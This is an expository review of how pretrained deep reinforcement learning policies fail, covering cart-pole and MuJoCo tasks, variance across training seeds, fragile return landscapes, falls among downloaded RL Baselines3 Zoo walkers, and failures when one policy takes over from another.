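# Robustness and failure modes of pretrained deep reinforcement learning policies

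## Trained policies, simulated control tasks and what counts as failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network maps the agent's observations to actions, a mapping called the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights over thousands or millions of interactions with an environment, usually a simulation. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of the network can run it.

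Many of these frozen policies score at or near the maximum on the task they were trained on. Some still fall over from a slightly unusual starting position, or lose almost half their score when their observations contain small errors. Researchers call such policies brittle, and call a policy robust if it keeps working under disturbance. Both words cover several properties, and a policy can have some without the others.

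### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution μ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent receives an observation instead of the full state, which makes the process partially observable. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, match this partially observable version to the commands of their software library, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym. "Reset" draws a starting state from μ and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action as input, advances the simulation, and returns a new observation and a reward.

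A policy and its environment form a closed loop. Each action changes the next observation, which determines the next action, so the effect of one poor choice can grow or shrink over the rest of the run.

One run from reset to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training looks for weights that maximise the expected return,

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over starting states, random transitions and any randomness in the policy. Because it is an average, a policy can come close to the best possible value and still do very badly from a few rare starts.

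### Cart-pole

Cart-pole is the smallest task in common use, and the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Cart Pole* specifies it in full. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The policy receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At every step it must push the cart left or right, always with the same force. At the start, the simulator sets each of the four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, which for the angle means a lean of less than 3°. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise it stops after 500 steps. The maximum return is therefore 500 (200 in an older version with a shorter limit).

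Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways for an episode to end. Termination occurs when the episode reaches a state that finishes the task, whether the outcome is good or bad, and truncation occurs when it reaches a time limit. Under this distinction, a cart-pole episode fails if it terminates, because the pole has tipped too far or the cart has left its range, and passes if it lasts the full 500 steps. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) apply the same rule in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

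### The simulated tasks

Most experiments on trained policies use a small stock of environments:

- Classic control comprises cart-pole, Pendulum, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that the policy must swing up) and Mountain Car (a car that has to build up momentum between two hills to reach a flag). The physics is simple and leaves out collisions.
- Lunar Lander uses a physics engine with contact forces. The policy fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a pad, with a bonus of 100 for landing and a penalty of 100 for crashing.
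- MuJoCo is a physics engine for jointed bodies. Gymnasium includes eleven MuJoCo tasks, among them a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid, and the policy usually controls the torque at each joint.
- PyBullet, another engine, has its own versions of several of these bodies. They are heavier and have more realistic torque limits, which makes them somewhat harder to learn, according to Gillen, Ozmen and Byl (2021), in *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*.
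- The DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, built on MuJoCo, standardises the scoring. In its benchmark tasks each step earns between 0 and 1, and each test episode lasts 1,000 steps.
- The Atari environments run old console games such as Pong and Breakout in an emulator, and policies typically play them from the screen image.

### The training algorithms

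A few algorithms produced most of the policies that researchers have tested. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore needs a small set of discrete actions, as in cart-pole or Atari. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how much each update can change them. It works with both discrete actions and continuous ones, such as torques.

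SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) are designed for continuous actions and reuse stored experience. SAC learns a stochastic policy and rewards it for staying random, while TD3 learns a deterministic policy and adds noise to its actions during training. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG, an older algorithm whose performance is especially prone to sudden drops during training. Collections of trained policies also include A2C, a forerunner of PPO, and TQC, a later algorithm based on SAC. Unlike these algorithms, Dreamer first learns a model of the environment, then trains the policy on trajectories the model generates. It uses new experience from the simulator mainly to improve the model.

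### Pretrained policies and how people run them

A pretrained or off-the-shelf policy has finished training, and a tester uses its weights unchanged. Some come from the code repositories that researchers publish with their papers. The largest convenient source is the RL Baselines3 Zoo, a companion to the Stable-Baselines3 library. In late 2024 it held more than 200 trained agents, according to ecosyste.ms' *RL Baselines3 Zoo*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the project's description. The Zoo's maintainers warn there that each published score comes from one training run and is not a quantitative benchmark. They offer the scores as a check on the best performance an algorithm can reach.

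The Zoo's PPO policy for cart-pole is typical. Its public description, Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing CartPole-v1*, lists 100,000 steps of training and a mean return of 500.00, the maximum on the standard task, with a spread of 0.00.

Training adds randomness so that an agent can find out whether actions other than the one it currently prefers are better. DQN occasionally picks an action at random, PPO and SAC sample from a learned distribution, and DDPG and TD3 add noise. Exploration has no purpose once the weights are frozen, so testers usually switch the randomness off and take the most likely action at every step. This makes episodes repeatable and, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, frequently improves performance. But the deterministic policy is, strictly, a different policy from the random one that PPO or SAC optimised. Gillen and colleagues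 took agents from the Zoo, tuned the weights further using only deterministic episodes, and in most cases obtained somewhat higher and often more consistent returns.

### Failure as a function

Return alone is a poor measure of failure. Every successful cart-pole episode earns exactly 500, so the score doesn't distinguish narrow successes from comfortable ones. In other tasks, an episode that ends in failure can still earn a high return. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the example of a simulated car that earns reward for driving above 60 miles per hour. A car going far too fast to control collects a high return until it crashes.

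Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave the definition that suits testing best. Let x be the starting condition and let Z stand for all the randomness in the policy and the environment. Failure is then a function c(x, Z) that equals 1 if the episode violates a stated condition and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is its average,

p = E[c(X, Z)],

with the starting condition X drawn from a stated distribution. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) has a broader version, in which the input is a whole sequence of disturbances and a failure is any outcome that breaks a written specification. That version also covers interference during the episode.

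Cart-pole's physics has no randomness, so under a deterministic policy Z drops out and the starting state alone decides the outcome. The permitted starting states form a four-dimensional box in which every point either passes or fails. The simulator picks starts uniformly, so p is the fraction of the box's volume that fails. If the tester enlarges the box, p can change even though the network has not.

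The failure condition is a choice, and some environments leave it entirely to the tester. In the PyBullet walking task, the simulator stops the episode when any part other than a foot touches the ground or when a fall looks imminent, and Gillen and colleagues counted every such early stop as a failure. Control Suite tasks have no terminal states, so a humanoid that has fallen over keeps collecting little reward until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Uesato and colleagues, testing a MuJoCo humanoid, counted a failure whenever its head dropped below a fixed height. These rules can't be used to tell whether the policy was to blame, because some starts may be hopeless for any policy. Researchers call a failure a fault if a better policy would have avoided it from the same start.

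### Five questions about one policy

Someone who asks whether a cart-pole policy is robust may have any of five tests in mind.

| Question | What the tester varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Do other training runs succeed? | The random seed of the training run | Algorithm, settings and task |
| Does it fail from ordinary starts? | The starting state, within its usual range | The policy and the physics |
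| Do tiny state changes alter its behaviour? | The state, once, by a minute amount | The policy and the physics |
| Can an adversary defeat it? | For example the readings, at each step, in the most harmful way within a limit | The policy and the physics |
| Does it survive a changed task? | For example gravity or the length of the pole | The policy |

Repeated training runs test the algorithm. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) separates variation within and between training runs from variation between episodes of one fixed policy. Only the variation between episodes matters to someone who has downloaded a trained network. In September 2025, another user's PPO policy for cart-pole on Hugging Face averaged 214 over ten episodes, with a standard deviation of 148. Differences in code or settings could explain this result as well as an unlucky seed could,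 but neither cause makes the Zoo's policy, which scores a perfect 500, any worse. An unreliable algorithm can yield an excellent policy if its users train many times and keep the best result. Even when ten runs all reach 500, the resulting policies may share the same weakness.

A policy that succeeds from ordinary starts may fail from others. Lin and colleagues tested a PPO policy on cart-pole from a wider range of starting states. They let the cart begin up to 0.9 units off centre, 18 times the usual limit, and at up to six times the usual speed, but kept the pole's angle and angular velocity close to their normal ranges. The policy failed in 226 of 100,000 episodes. This rate does not represent PPO in general, because they had retrained until they found a policy with at least one failure and fewer than 500. But a short test can easily miss such failures. Over 20 episodes, the upper end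 of what Stable-Baselines3 suggests for a routine evaluation, this policy would have no failures about 96% of the time. Policies can also fail from ordinary starts, and one Zoo policy for the PyBullet walker fell in more than 40% of its episodes.

In cart-pole, a policy can be sensitive to tiny changes in state without failing, or fail without being sensitive to them. The policy can only push left or right, so two states that differ by a billionth can receive opposite pushes if they lie on either side of the border between the two actions. *package fehu*, an OCaml port of the environment, lists a force of 10, a cart mass of 1, a pole mass of 0.1 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. With those values, opposite pushes leave the two carts' velocities about 0.4 apart after a single step, eight times the largest starting velocity. Later pushes may close or widen the gap, but if both carts stay within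 bounds for 500 steps, both episodes have the same return of 500 even though they went differently. A policy that always pushes left, by contrast, drops the pole within about ten steps from any ordinary start, and a tiny change to the start barely changes the fall.

In the usual cart-pole experiment, the adversary falsifies the policy's readings without changing the cart itself. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a DQN policy with accurate readings achieved the maximum score of 200 on the older version of the task. Adversarial errors of at most 0.075 reduced its score to 105, while uniform random noise of magnitude 0.5, more than six times as large, reduced it only to 145. This policy was therefore vulnerable to small adversarial errors even though it scored perfectly with accurate readings and tolerated random noise fairly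 well.

Surviving an attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker never learned to attack well. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore treats a test as vacuous if an attacker trained on the ordinary cart-pole reward never ended an episode during its own training. The pole can stay up so long that such an attacker has almost nothing to learn from, so a second attacker in the same experiments is rewarded for any lean or drift it causes, however small. If the adversary is allowed to leave the readings unchanged, a policy that withstands every permitted attack from a given starting state also succeeds from that state without an attack. But an experiment can try only some of the permitted attacks, so it cannot show that a policy withstands all of them.

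Changing the task alters what the actions do. If the pole is twice as long or gravity is stronger, the policy still receives four numbers and chooses between two pushes, but the same push in the same state now leads to a different next state. The responses it learned may be too weak or too late. A guarantee against reading errors of 0.05 does not cover this, because it assumes the original physics. Balancing the longer pole also does not show that the policy could cope with false readings.

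## Differences between training runs and between neighbouring policies

A published reinforcement learning score is usually an average over several training runs, but a downloaded policy is a single checkpoint from one run. Policies from runs that differ only in their random seed can differ greatly in quality, which makes algorithms hard to compare. Within a run, one more weight update can turn a policy that walks into one that falls, so the quality of the saved policy depends partly on when training stopped.

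### Runs that differ only in their seed

The seed fixes the pseudo-random numbers that training uses, for example to set the initial weights and choose exploratory actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies for HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, changing only the seed. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a forerunner of PPO. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed enough to look like results from a better algorithm and a worse one. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 for a gap that large arising by chance.

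Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a result is possible but not how common it is. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes the same effect for DDPG as well as TRPO, and notes that several public codebases included a search for the best seed. Few researchers ran enough seeds to notice the problem. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper.

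Returns also depended on the code and settings. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, five runs each, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The gap between the highest and the lowest is about six times its standard error, so random seeds are unlikely to explain it. With PPO, replacing a policy network of two 64-unit layers with one of 400 and 300 units lowered the average return from 2,201 to −1,180. Knowing only that a policy was "trained with PPO" therefore gives little idea of how good it is.

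### Reporting results from a few runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how far researchers had been misled by using few runs. The team used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most earlier results on it came from three or five runs. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

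The usual summary was the median across games of each game's average score, which varied so much that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it well. Published medians put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggested the opposite order. Some of the reported progress came from the scoring rule. The paper that introduced the CURL algorithm used a rule that favoured the best score reached during training over the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, it scored far above CURL's published result. They also re-examined six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten.

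Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs on all games. To estimate its uncertainty, they redraw the runs at random many times, with replacement and separately for each game, and recalculate the mean each time. They report the interval that holds the middle 95% of the results. In their tests, these intervals were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with this kind of interval as its main measure.

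The interquartile mean describes typical performance well, but it discards the worst quarter of the results, so it is a poor guide to failures. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve that includes bad runs by showing the share of runs above each possible score.

### Why some runs never learn

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of the differences between seeds. They trained DrQ-v2, a relative of DDPG that controls simulated bodies from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of the five Control Suite tasks where its results varied most. On the walker task, most of the variation came from a few runs that failed to learn early on and never recovered.

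Unlucky starting conditions did not explain these failures. Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first, randomly collected experience, but were otherwise independent. If starting conditions had caused the failures, the two runs in a pair would have tended to fail together, but their scores were almost uncorrelated. Poor early image processing was not the main cause either. Copying the image-processing layers from a successful run only reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 181 to 174, averaged over the five tasks.

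Another experiment tested whether the tasks were too sensitive to the policy's exact actions by replacing a growing share of trained policies' actions with random ones. The score fell gradually, which suggests that the tasks tolerate occasional mistakes. Random replacement is a limited test, though, because unrelated errors can cancel out, whereas a small change to the weights alters the policy's response in the same way every time it meets the same state.

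They did find a cause in the last step of the policy network, which uses the tanh function to squeeze each raw output into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is almost flat for inputs far from zero, so changing the weights there barely changes the action, and training receives almost no signal about how to improve. In the failed runs, the actions stayed close to −1 or 1 throughout. Most successful runs also began this way, but their actions later moved away from these extremes.

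The most effective single remedy was to rescale the outputs of the last hidden layer to a fixed length, which keeps the input to tanh from growing too large. Bjorck and colleagues combined it with a penalty on large raw outputs and some extra early training for the image layers. Over 40 seeds, this combination reduced the average standard deviation on the five tasks from 181.0 to 81.8 and raised the average score from 404.8 to 594.0. On the walker task, the standard deviation fell from 350.1 to 6.2. With further changes for tasks with rare rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of its original value. Scores were worse on two of the 21 tasks with the combined remedy. The experiments show that much of the variation between seeds came from a correctable design flaw, but they covered only one algorithm, and policies without a tanh output may need different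 remedies.

### Returns around a trained policy

Even a run that learns well can pass through fragile policies. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied the return landscape, the function R(θ) that maps a policy's weights θ to its return. They used deterministic policies, deterministic physics and a fixed starting state, so any difference in return had to come from the weights.

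To explore a policy's neighbourhood, they calculated a single training update from a random batch of experience, ran the updated policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps and recorded its return. They did this 1,000 times for each policy, starting from the original weights each time and using a different batch. The 600 policies came from ten points in each of 60 training runs, 20 each for TD3, SAC and PPO. Most of the experiments used Brax, a simulator that can run many episodes in parallel.

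Policies with the same average return after an update could have very different spreads. Many had a long tail of low returns, which Rahn and colleagues measured with the left-tail probability,

P(0 ≤ Y < m/2),

where Y is the return after one random update and m is the most common value of Y. For the more fragile policies it reached roughly 10%, meaning that about one update in ten produced less than half the usual return. The tails also appeared when episodes began from other states that the agent had visited in training. In a smaller experiment on four Atari games, single updates to PPO policies again changed the return a great deal, though the distributions had different shapes.

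The low returns came from sudden accidents. Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing episodes from the same neighbourhood and compared the rewards step by step. The two policies in a pair usually collected reward at almost the same rate until one made a misstep. In the walker task, the body then fell and the episode ended. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so the body instead got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Fragility was also visible in the policies' movement. Two SAC hopper policies had similar returns, but the one with the noisy neighbourhood had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other stayed upright and could be slower.

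Researchers blended the weights of two policies, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α going from 0 to 1. When the policies came from different runs, many blends scored less than a tenth as much as the weaker policy. Scores this low were much rarer when the policies came from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. A fragile policy can therefore be connected to a more stable one from the same run, with a similar return, by a path in weight space that never passes through bad policies.

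Rahn and colleagues stabilised existing policies by filtering TD3 updates. Before accepting an update, their method samples the returns obtained after one further update from the current weights and from the proposed weights. It rejects the proposal if the average of the worst returns is too much lower for the proposed weights. Forty updates with this filter lowered the left-tail probability more than forty ordinary updates did. The filter takes a lot of computation because it simulates many episodes for every proposed update.

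### How a smooth loss can go with a jagged return

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures error over a batch of individual steps, but the return depends on the whole episode. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) examined this mismatch in behaviour cloning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded episodes. The experts were SAC policies for MuJoCo tasks, and the loss was the difference between the copy's actions and the expert's.

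On the walker task, the loss fell smoothly during training while the return swung wildly, sometimes from one update to the next. A closer test started from one good set of weights and calculated two updates from two random batches. Moving the weights in small steps along both directions gave a grid of neighbouring policies, and the return of each was averaged over 20 episodes. Across the grid, the loss changed almost linearly, while the return jumped erratically.

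Suppose, for example, that an expert leaves a quantity x unchanged at every step, and an imperfect copy adds 1% of x each time. On the expert's states, the squared error of each action is only 0.0001x². But the copy acts on states that its earlier errors have already changed, so after 1,000 steps x has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A copy that subtracts 1% has the same loss but shrinks x almost to zero, and a tiny change in the weights can turn one copy into the other. Block and colleagues proved more generally that, for an episode of H steps and errors of relative size δ, there are tasks where the loss is at most of order Hδ² but the lost return can grow exponentially with Hδ. The average rate of such growth is called the Lyapunov exponent, and it links jagged returns to chaos.

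Falls make the return even more jagged. A walker that almost loses its balance earns nearly full reward, but one that leans slightly further falls and earns nothing more, so the return drops sharply.

Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Larger networks, standard regularisation and even unlimited fresh data did not stop the swings. Smaller update steps and larger batches helped, but made training slower or more expensive. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

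θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ,

where θ is the newest set of weights, γ is a small number and θ̃ is the policy that the user keeps. This greatly reduced the swings and never lowered performance in their experiments. It fits the blending results of Rahn and colleagues, since a running average only mixes policies from one run.

It is less clear how strongly these findings apply to reinforcement learning itself. Block and colleagues thought the effect was weaker when an agent learns from its own experience. However, Rahn and colleagues cloned TD3 policies and found that the clones had, on average, about the same left-tail probability as the originals. The training data may explain the difference. Block and colleagues used only the expert's own episodes, while Rahn and colleagues trained their clones on every state the teacher's training run had visited up to that point, including those reached by earlier,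 worse policies.

### Training for a quieter neighbourhood

Sampling hundreds of possible updates is too slow for routine training. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, proposed a cheaper way to steer PPO away from fragile policies. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Their version predicts a whole distribution of returns, then penalises the policy for reaching states where that distribution is lopsided (high skewness) or has heavy tails (high kurtosis). They trained ten seeds on each of four Brax tasks and measured the standard deviation of the return after one random update:

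| Task | Plain PPO | PPO with update rejection | Skewness penalty | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 98 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 288 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 142 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 227 | 196 |

Here, update rejection means the filter that Rahn and colleagues devised. The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75% on Walker2D with a comparable return, but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Predicting a distribution without a penalty was not enough, and it raised the spread to 1,246 on Walker2D. Jabs and colleagues suggest that plain PPO does well where its critic already tracks how much returns vary. The critic's correlation with this variation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and only 0.20 on Walker2D, but four tasks are too few to establish that explanation.

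The training algorithm also affects how much a policy's weights can change before it fails. Evolution strategies train a policy by testing many randomly altered copies of its weights and moving towards the better ones, so they favour weights whose neighbours also perform well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares them with PPO on classic control tasks and simple grid worlds. The paper tests each policy that solved its task by making 64 randomly altered copies and increasing the size of the alterations until a set share of the copies fail. Policies from evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies from PPO did, depending on the threshold for failure.

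### Choosing one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Its neighbours do not affect what it does if the weights stay unchanged, but they matter if the user trains it further, because the first few updates could break it. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with quiet neighbourhoods might cope better with unexpected disturbances in use, but they did not test this. A user can check the neighbourhood without the original training data by adding a little random noise to the weights and running the altered copies. Rahn and colleagues did this in some experiments, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003.

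The advertised score tends to be too high if the publisher used it to choose the checkpoint. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good, and each is evaluated once with normally distributed noise. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of the same risk when choosing among seeds.

Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) encountered the problem on a physical cart-pole in *NFQ2.0*. Their task was harder than the usual simulated one because the pole started hanging down, so the policy had to swing it up before balancing it. They used an updated version of neural fitted Q-iteration, a forerunner of DQN. After every training episode, they ran the current policy once without exploration, for up to 400 steps.

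In one of the five training runs by Lange and colleagues, the policy from episode 74 had the best single evaluation. It brought the pole to within 10° of upright after 59 steps and kept it there. They then retested it and four later policies from the same run that had also looked good, giving each five more trials of up to 4,800 steps (four minutes) from random starting positions. The policy from episode 74 now averaged 75.6 steps to get the pole up, and 1.68° from upright while balancing. The policy from episode 134, which they judged the best of the five, averaged 71.4 steps and 1.24°. The policy from episode 105 had also passed its single evaluation, but in several of the longer trials it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it.

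Chance was only part of the reason. Each evaluation began wherever training had left the cart, as soon as the computer had finished updating the network. The updates took longer as data accumulated, which gave the pole more time to stop swinging, so later policies started with less energy. The single evaluations therefore favoured early policies. Some later policies also got terrible scores because they happened to start near the end of the track. When Lange and colleagues retested these policies from random positions, they did about as well as their neighbours. Lange and colleagues recommend using the short evaluations only to pick candidates, then using longer tests to choose between them.

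## Failures of downloaded policies from ordinary and unfamiliar starting states

Some episodes end in a fall even when nobody disturbs the policy, the physics is the same as in training, and the starting state lies in the usual range. Failures become much more common when a policy starts in a state it rarely reached in training, even if another policy could continue from that state without trouble.

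### Falls among downloaded walkers

Gillen and colleagues tested six policies from the RL Baselines3 Zoo on the PyBullet walking task, each trained with a different algorithm. They switched off action noise so that only the starting state varied, and drew starting states from the same distribution as in training. They measured each policy's return over 100 episodes and counted its falls from 300 starting states. They then tuned the policies' weights and repeated both tests. The table gives mean returns with standard deviations.

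| Algorithm | Return before tuning | Falls before | Return after tuning | Falls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 785 ± 389 | 19.33% | 913 ± 269 | 12.00% |
| PPO | 2,108 ± 16 | 0.00% | 2,250 ± 194 | 0.33% |
| DDPG | 1,432 ± 720 | 42.67% | 1,896 ± 376 | 4.00% |
| TD3 | 2,218 ± 195 | 12.33% | 2,411 ± 8 | 1.67% |
| SAC | 2,290 ± 35 | 2.33% | 2,413 ± 14 | 0.67% |
| TQC | 2,540 ± 558 | 5.67% | 2,812 ± 9 | 0.00% |

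Before tuning, the TQC policy had the highest mean return but fell after 17 of the 300 starts. The PPO policy never fell, but its mean return was about a sixth lower. Walking faster earns more reward, so a fast policy can gain enough in its good episodes to offset its falls. The standard deviation of the returns is also an unreliable guide to how often a policy falls. TD3 fell more than twice as often as TQC, but its returns varied only about a third as much, possibly because a fall late in an episode reduces the return only slightly.

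These figures are for six particular policies, and another training run of the same algorithm could give a different rate. Gillen and colleagues chose the walker because its policies failed more often than those for the other bodies, so the rates are not typical of the Zoo.

### Repairing a policy by random search

The repair ignores the original training algorithm and searches for better weights directly. Like the evolution strategies described earlier, it tries out randomly altered copies of the policy. One update to the weights θ has four steps:

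1. Draw 64 random changes, δ₁ to δ₆₄, each of which slightly alters every weight in the network.
2. For each change, build the two policies θ + δᵢ and θ − δᵢ and run each for one episode without action noise. Both episodes use the same random seed, so neither policy benefits from an easier start.
3. Subtract the second return from the first. A positive difference means that δᵢ points towards better weights, and a negative one means that it points away from them.
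4. Add up the changes, weighted by these differences, and move the weights in that direction:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ_R) Σ (Rᵢ⁺ − Rᵢ⁻) δᵢ

Here n is 64 and α sets the step size. Scaling by σ_R, the standard deviation of the returns, keeps the steps a similar size whether a task's rewards are in the tens or the thousands. Gillen and colleagues made 200 updates, or 25,600 episodes, which took minutes on a desktop processor. They shrank the steps and the random changes as the search went on, and used the same settings for every policy and task.

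Falls became rarer for five of the six walkers, though the A2C walker still fell from 12% of starts. The exception, PPO, went from no falls to one in 300 starts, which could easily be chance, since even zero falls in 300 starts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The spread of PPO's returns grew from 16 to 194, roughly what a single early fall in 100 episodes would cause.

The search also had mixed effects on other tasks. TD3's mean return on the hopper task rose slightly, but its standard deviation rose from 27 to 337. PPO's mean on the hardest version of a two-legged walking task stayed at 137. The search did not significantly improve results on a set of robot-arm tasks that give reward only when the arm reaches its goal. Gillen and colleagues compared each tuned policy with the untuned original, so the results don't separate the benefit of noise-free episodes from that of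 25,600 extra episodes.

In a second experiment, Gillen and colleagues divided the return by an estimate of how many dimensions the body's motion occupies. This estimate is low for a body that repeats the same gait precisely, so dividing by it rewards regular movement. The spread of returns shrank for all six walkers, from 558 to 13 for TQC, although mean return fell slightly for PPO, TD3 and SAC. They suspect that more regular movement also explains the reduction in falls, but left that for further work.

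### Newer tests of public checkpoints

*ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents design controllers, uses Zoo policies as reference points and re-evaluated them on random seeds reserved for grading. The TD3 policies returned 3,532 on the hopper and 4,701 on the walker, and the PPO policy returned 263.9 on Lunar Lander. The public humanoid policies did not work in the current simulator, so the benchmark uses a newly trained SAC policy instead. A software update can therefore break a policy whose weights have not changed.

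Details of the test can also change the score. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) examined vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They are not standard deep reinforcement learning policies, but people download and run them in the same way. One public model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 68% of episodes when the tester reset the random seed before each episode, and in 78% when the seeds continued in sequence. Also matching the original simulator version raised the success rate to 88%. The papers that introduced these models state neither setting.

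Newly trained policies still sometimes fall without a deliberate disturbance. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid followed changing speed commands in 1,024 runs of 30 seconds each and fell in 21 of them (2.1%). It fell in 4.2% of runs when it had to move through a series of target points.

### Taking over from another policy

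All these tests start a policy roughly where it started in training. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) instead let another policy, which they call the stranger, control the body for a while before the policy under test took over. They trained the policies themselves, ten with each of four algorithms on each of four MuJoCo bodies, 160 in all. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a version of PPO designed to withstand false observations, called SA-PPO on the humanoid and ATLA-PPO on the other bodies.

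A randomly chosen state would make an unfair test, because no policy can rescue a body that has already toppled too far. Lan and colleagues therefore had each stranger run 200 episodes and kept the 100 with the highest returns. From each of those episodes they took five states from which the stranger had continued for at least 500 more steps. The tested policy passed if it also lasted 500 steps, and failed if the simulator ended the episode first, normally because of a fall. Each failure is a fault in the sense defined earlier, because the stranger avoided it from the same state.

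The humanoid results, as percentages of episodes that failed, were:

| Policy tested | Regular test | After SAC | After TD3 | After PPO | After SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.92 | 38.0 | 33.6 | 48.8 | 83.8 |
| TD3 | 0.62 | 83.9 | 60.5 | 77.8 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 3.91 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 92.9 |
| SA-PPO | 0.12 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 77.0 |

PPO policies failed 3.9% of the time in regular testing but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO policies that differed only in random seed. SA-PPO failed at least 63.2% of the time, whichever other policies it took over from, so training against small errors in the observations did not prepare it for a large change of state. Failure rates also varied widely around the averages. SAC's average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points.

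Most failures came within 100 steps of the handover. Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid policy kept its balance by holding the upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from one policy to the next. A policy that takes over has to move the body from the previous policy's posture to its own without falling, which it seldom has to do in its own episodes.

The simulator's rule for a fall might have been too strict, so the researchers also let episodes continue after a fall and counted a failure only if the policy received a total reward below 500 over the next 500 steps. The normal total is about 2,800. SAC policies still failed in 30.6% of takeovers from other SAC policies.

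Policies that took over from other policies failed much less often on the four-legged ant, where no average failure rate was above 10%. On the walker and the hopper, average failure rates for policies that took over from others trained with the same algorithm ranged from 19.8% for TD3 on the hopper to 76.2% for ATLA-PPO on the walker.

Researchers had already run similar tests on Atari games. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) started policies from 100 points in a human professional's play of each game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, DQN's median over 49 games was 93.5% from ordinary starts and 47.5% from human starts, according to figures collected in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). The comparison is loose because episodes lasted up to 5 minutes from ordinary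 starts and up to 30 minutes from human starts. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) swapped one trained policy for another partway through the game Amidar, much as Lan and colleagues later did with simulated bodies.
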